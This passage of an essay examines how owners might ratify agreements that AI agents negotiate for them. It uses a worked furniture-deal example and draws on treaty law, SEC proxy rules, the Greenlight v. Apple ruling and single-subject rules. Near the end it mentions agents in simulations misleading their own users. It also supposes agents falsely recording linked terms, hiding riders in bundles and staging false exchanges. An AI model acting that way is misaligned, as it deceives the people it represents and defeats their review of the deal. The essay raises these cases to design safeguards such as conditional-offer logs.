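| Free strike-outs, shop may leave | 11 + 5 = 16 | 11 + 5 = 16 |
| Closed list with only the van on it | 7 + 11 = 18 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| Linked terms fall together | 7 + 11 = 18 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Choice between full and half returns | 9 + 8 = 17 | 7.5 + 8 = 15.5 |

Every row starts from the text the agents agreed on. The agents would bargain differently if they expected parts of it to be struck out, as the shop's agent did when it held back half of the payment.

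### Accepting or refusing the whole

With an up-or-down vote, the maker's owner approves in both versions, since 4 is better than nothing. The shop gets what its agent bargained for, and neither owner needs to know anything about the other's business. An owner who can't edit the result also has good reason to brief his agent carefully. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, about half of the users' gain came from careful briefing.

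But the mistake stays in the deal. Without the returns clause the maker would have 11, so he would do better by refusing the deal only if that clause took away more than 11. The vote lets him block only mistakes that outweigh everything else he gained.

### Free strike-outs

If the maker may strike out terms, he strikes out returns whether or not his agent made a mistake, which leaves him with 11 and the shop with 5. When the agent was right, this transfers value from the shop to the maker and lowers the total by 2. When the agent was wrong, it corrects a mistake, but the total rises by only 1, because returns cost the maker 7 and are worth 6 to the shop. Of the 7 he gains, 6 comes from a shop that did nothing wrong.

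The shop's owner can't tell the two cases apart, because a maker whose agent got everything right would also claim that returns were ruining him. Her freedom to leave doesn't help much either, since she would lose 5 by leaving. It only stops him from also striking out exclusive sales.

If these two cases were the only possibilities, agents would have to misread returns in more than two deals out of three before the right to strike out clauses raised the total on average. The threshold is lower when the mistakes are larger. Suppose returns cost the maker 12. He would refuse the whole agreement in an up-or-down vote and both sides would get nothing, whereas striking out the clause saves a deal worth 16 in total. If all mistakes were that size, strike-outs would be worthwhile once mistakes occurred in more than one deal in nine. The real thresholds are higher, because these sums leave out the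 concessions that a wary negotiator never makes.

Free strike-outs are therefore most attractive for new or poorly briefed agents, and where the other side has many customers and can absorb an occasional loss. They are least attractive between two small businesses that both depend on the deal.

### A list fixed before the bargaining

The parties could instead agree beforehand which terms either owner may strike out, much as the Law of the Sea Convention lists the kinds of dispute that a state may keep out of the convention's courts. Because they agree on the list before making any concessions, neither owner loses a promised benefit when the other strikes out a listed term.

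It is hard to decide which clauses to put on the list. In the furniture bargain, the van could be removed without disturbing the other trades, but both sides like it, so neither owner would ever strike it out. If the list includes returns, the maker can escape that clause, but the shop's agent will know it can't count on returns and will offer less for them. If it again holds back half of the payment in advance, the maker ends up with 7 and the shop with 6.5, whether or not the maker's agent made a mistake. The list works better for extras with their own price, such as a £40-a-month parking space in a lease. A tenant who strikes out the space also stops paying for it, so the landlord loses little.

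Someone also has to foresee which terms will matter, and agents that settle dozens of points may raise subjects neither owner thought of. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) proposes a more flexible arrangement for companies, in which a person decides beforehand what the agent may not settle alone. A purchasing agent might discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 but would have to ask if the supplier wanted $62,000. It would also need approval to commit the company to volumes or exclusivity, and the software would check each draft message for wording that sounded binding. If the maker's owner had reserved returns in this way, he would have seen the clause while the shop's agent could still ask for something else in its place.

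Zhao and Li also stop the agent from bargaining until it has learned enough. They divide the number of facts it knows by the number on a checklist, so an agent that knows four facts out of six scores 0.67 and has to ask another question if the threshold is 0.7. The checklist covers facts about the other side, such as when a candidate could start work, so an agent could score 1 and still have misunderstood its own user. A second checklist for the user's wishes would be easy to add. The proposal includes worked examples and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results yet.

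### Terms that fall together

A procedure can also let the owner strike out any term, provided the term paired with it is removed too. This writes into the agreement a link that the Netherlands made by objection. When other states rejected the dispute settlement procedures attached to the Vienna Convention's rules on ending treaties, the Netherlands declined to apply those rules between itself and them.

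Suppose the agents recorded two trades. The shop pays in advance in return for exclusive sales, and it shares the van in return for the right to send furniture back.

| Linked pair | Maker, agent right | Maker, agent misread returns | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance and exclusive sales | +6 | +6 | +4 |
| Shared van and returns | +1 | −2 | +7 |

When the agent was right, each pair of terms leaves both owners better off, so neither would want to strike out a pair, even if each had the right to. The same owners ended up with only a van when they could strike out individual terms.

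This works only if the agents link every concession to another one. If they had not linked exclusive sales to anything, the maker would strike out that term alone and have 9, leaving the shop with 4.

This protection has a drawback when the agent was wrong. The van and the returns clause together now cost the maker 2, so he strikes out both and ends with 6, while the shop falls to 4. The total drops from 15 to 10, although removing returns alone would have raised it to 16. Both owners would then like the van back, which is worth 5 to him and 1 to her. If he pays her 3 a year for it, each has 8. So the link can turn a unilateral deletion into a short negotiation over one clause, if the owners are still willing to talk.

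The result also depends on which terms the agents paired. Suppose they had linked returns to payment in advance, and the van to exclusive sales. Both pairs would again benefit both sides when the agent was right. But to reject returns, the maker would now have to give up advance payment, which is worth 8 to him, so he would accept a loss of 7 on returns and stay at 4. The correct pairing depends on how the bargaining went and can't be worked out from the four clauses or their values. Many negotiations have no single correct pairing, because one large concession is traded for several small ones.

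### A choice between complete packages

The agents could draft more than one agreement and let the owner pick. Suppose they add a version in which the maker takes back only half of the unsold furniture, a term worth −2 to him and 3 to the shop. This package gives him 9 if his agent was right and 7.5 if it misread the clause, and gives the shop 8 in both cases. He picks it either way. The shop would rather he took the original, but 8 is better than the 5 it would get with strike-outs or the nothing it would get if he refused.

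The shop's agent can do better by offering only packages that the shop values equally. Half the returns are worth 3 to the shop and all of them are worth 6, so it could ask for exactly those sums in their place:

| Package | Shop | Maker, agent right | Maker, agent misread returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full returns | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Half returns, maker pays 3 a year | 11 | 6 | 4.5 |
| No returns, maker pays 6 a year | 11 | 5 | 5 |

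Now a maker keeps the full clause if his agent was right and pays to get out of it if his agent was wrong. The totals, 18 and 16 respectively, are the highest that any procedure here reaches in each case. The shop doesn't need to know whether the agent made a mistake. In Fatima and colleagues' package procedure, the proposer makes one offer and needs some idea of what the other side wants. With a menu, the proposer only needs to know what its own side wants, and the person choosing picks the option they prefer.

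Negotiation researchers call these "multiple equivalent simultaneous offers". *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing them with a single package offer. Negotiators who offered a choice got better outcomes for themselves because recipients saw the choice as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. Joint outcomes also improved, since a set of offers is more likely to include one that suits the recipient, and the offerers gained a reputation for cooperation.

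That is encouraging, but these were first offers between people who then kept bargaining. An owner who reads a menu at the end can't bargain further to improve it. The finding that offerers did better for themselves is also only partly reassuring, because Leonardelli and colleagues attribute part of the gain to stronger anchoring, meaning that the opening offers pulled the final terms towards the offerer.

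*How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recommends building a menu by giving each option points, such as 100 for a job in London and 50 for one in New York, and then assembling packages with about the same total. It reports that three is a good number to offer. An agent could produce three in seconds from its user's briefing. But the shop's owner loses if her agent has her points wrong. If returns were really worth 9 to her, the package without them would leave her with 11, when the full agreement was worth 14.

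The person choosing can't check that the packages are equivalent for the other side. *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a software company whose profits rose after it began offering customers a choice of packages. It offered the same product for $1 million with payment in 30 days or $1.5 million with payment in 120. A customer who took the later date was paying half a million dollars for 90 days of credit, so the seller was probably not indifferent between the two. A menu can therefore include a poor package that makes another look generous.

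A menu also lets an owner correct a mistake only if the packages differ on the clause that contains it. If all three packages contained full returns and differed only in the delivery dates, the maker's owner would be no better off than with an up-or-down vote. One remedy is to let him name the clause that bothers him and have the agents build packages that offer different versions of it.

### Who decides which terms are linked?

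Linking protects trades only if the agents record them honestly, and both agents may have reasons not to. The shop does best if its agent calls everything linked, because the procedure then becomes an up-or-down vote and the shop gets 11 instead of the 5 it would get with free strike-outs. The maker's agent may go along with this to get the deal approved. Some of the agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations misled their own users.

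Agents could also hide a bad term by linking it to good ones. Suppose that late in the talks the shop's agent adds a clause making the maker pay for the shop's window display. The display costs the maker 3 and is worth only 2 to the shop, which gives nothing in return. The maker's agent accepts the clause and records it as linked to payment in advance and exclusive sales. Those two terms were worth 6 to the maker, so the bundle is still worth 3 and he keeps it. He ends up with 4 and the shop with 13.

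Gilbert (2006), in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, argues that trading votes in legislatures, known as logrolling, is not necessarily harmful, whereas "riding", attaching an unpopular measure to a popular one, is a different and more threatening practice. Suppose that, of a hundred voters, 35 want a bridge, 25 want a harbour and 40 want neither. Each project fails on its own, but if both groups would rather have the two projects than none, they can pass a joint proposal by 60 to 40. This is a trade, since each group needed the other's votes. Now suppose 60 voters want the bridge, and its promoter adds a tax exemption for his own company. The exemption is a rider, because the bridge already had a majority. It passes if the 60 want the bridge more than they mind the exemption.

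In the furniture bargain, returns are part of a trade and the window display is a rider. Lawmakers in at least two settings have tried to require such bundles to be split.

### Separate votes for shareholders

Most shareholders of American companies vote by proxy, on a form that the company sends out. In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, adopted rules that require the form to have a box for each separate matter, "whether or not related to or conditioned on the approval of other matters". The SEC's reasons were that shareholders should be able to tell the board what they think of each matter, and that the board should not be able to make them accept one thing to get another.

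The federal judge Sullivan (2013) applied the rules in *Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc* to one proposal with four changes to Apple's charter. One change would make it easier to require a majority vote for directors. Another would stop the board from issuing preferred stock, which has greater rights than ordinary shares, unless shareholders approved. The other two would give Apple's shares a nominal value, which would save on state fees, and tidy up the text. The hedge fund Greenlight, which owned 1.3 million Apple shares, had been urging the company to issue preferred stock to return money to investors. Greenlight supported at least two of the changes but opposed the one on preferred stock, so it asked Apple to split the proposal. Apple refused, and Greenlight sued.

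Apple argued that it was asking shareholders a single question, whether to amend the charter. Sullivan replied that this reasoning would exempt all but the most blatant bundles. He gave no weight to the fact that other companies did the same, or that the SEC had not objected. Apple also called the remaining changes technical, but it had told the court that the vote on directors was needed to comply with state law and that a delay would cost money. Shareholders who opposed the change to preferred stock therefore had to risk noncompliance and the cost of a delay to vote against it. Finally, Apple argued that all four changes favoured shareholders, and Sullivan answered that this was for the shareholders to decide.

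The judge stopped the vote on 22 February 2013, five days before Apple's annual meeting. He thought shareholders were harmed by having to cast a vote that did not represent their opinion, whatever the result. Apple put the changes to separate votes in 2014 and shareholders approved them, so separate votes seem to have mattered more for letting shareholders express their opinions than for the outcome. This is a reason to value a choice over each term even when most people would approve.

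The ruling doesn't carry over directly to the maker and the shop, because Apple's board wrote all four changes itself and no other party had conceded one to get another. But the SEC's rule requires a separate box even for matters that depend on one another, so a company may make one change conditional on another as long as each has its own box. The maker's owner could likewise get a box for each clause, with a note beside the returns clause saying that refusing it also removes the van. The shop's agent would have to state what, if anything, depended on the display.

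### One subject for each ballot measure

The other setting is the citizens' initiative, which lets voters in 24 American states put a proposed law on the ballot. Eighteen of these states limit each initiative to a single subject, according to Marshfield's *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (2026). Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule* counts 43 state constitutions that limit each act of the legislature to one subject.

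The rule is much older than the initiative. Roman law banned the bundling of unrelated provisions in 98 BC because lawmakers had been passing unpopular measures by attaching them to popular ones. When Pennsylvania delegates debated such a rule in 1837, one complained of a bill to open a road in Bedford County that also divorced a man from his wife. Bundling canal projects was a costlier problem. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh wanted a route to the Ohio River but held only 19 per cent of the seats in the legislature, so they bought rural votes with branch lines. The branches took 55 per cent of the spending, made no profit, and helped push the state into default in 1842. Both sides got something they wanted, but it was a bad trade because the taxpayers who bore much of the cost had no part in it.

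Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, defend the rule for initiatives, though they accept that a particular trade can do good. They argue that beneficial trades need "faithful agents of the citizenry who can bargain with one another". Tens of thousands of voters can't bargain, and the sponsor who drafts an initiative doesn't represent them, so the average bundle on a ballot is probably harmful. AI agents can clearly bargain, and they can do it quickly and at little cost. It is less certain that they are faithful, and the case for trusting their bundles depends on whether they are.

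Cooter and Gilbert also propose a test for what counts as one subject, according to a University of Virginia School of Law summary of their work. A court should ask whether voters' support for one part depends on whether the other part becomes law. The parts may stay together if it does, but must appear separately if voters can judge each one independently.

This test gives the wrong answer for the furniture bargain. The maker's owner and the shop's owner can each judge the four terms independently, so the test would put every term to a separate decision, and only the van term would survive. The test works for ballots because the voters are deciding among themselves, and no other party has given something up in exchange. For a contract, a more useful test is whether the other side's consent depended on the term, which is close to the test for treaty clauses in Article 44(3) of the Vienna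 Convention. Cooter and Gilbert's test is still better when members of a board or club are deciding whether to vote on two clauses together.

Courts have applied the single-subject rule inconsistently, though more strictly since about 2000. In 2022, the highest court in Massachusetts removed a ballot initiative that would have classed drivers for ride-hailing companies as independent contractors. Marshfield argues that strict enforcement does more harm than the bundles do. He cites research finding that judges' own politics play a large and perhaps dominant part in these rulings, although a study by Gilbert found that the law has some influence too. He also cites evidence that voters in competitive campaigns are good at judging whether a compound measure improves on existing law. Cooter and Gilbert reply that their test would leave judges less room for their own views, because it depends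 on voters' preferences rather than the meaning of "subject".

Marshfield would have courts leave general policies alone and look harder at measures that benefit particular people or places. He also suggests that a court which finds a bundle improper should divide it into separate questions instead of removing it from the ballot. For an agreement between two parties, dividing it is gentler than cancelling the whole, but only if the other side may withdraw after seeing the answers. Without that right, a reviewer who wrongly split the van from the returns clause would give the maker the same gain at the other side's expense as letting him strike out terms freely.

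The experience with ballots is a reason not to let an outsider decide from the finished text which terms belong together. A reviewer would have more evidence if the agents kept a record as they bargained. Whenever one agent offered a term on condition that it got another, both would log the offer, and two terms would count as linked only if the log contained a matching pair of offers. The window display would not count as linked, because the shop's agent never offered anything for it. Zhao and Li already want a log of each decision so that people can audit their agents, and conditional offers would be one more kind of entry.

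The way the log is presented to the owner also matters. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai found that their participants could handle three issues but not five, and they advise designers to show people where a negotiation stands without telling them what to offer. For a ratifier, this could mean showing which other terms would be lost if he rejected a clause, without recommending that he keep it. Agents could still stage a false exchange, for instance by demanding something their side didn't want and then dropping it in return for a concession. The maker's owner could ask a different AI system to check the log before he approves, but that system would have to work out what the shop had really wanted, which the shop has no reason to reveal.
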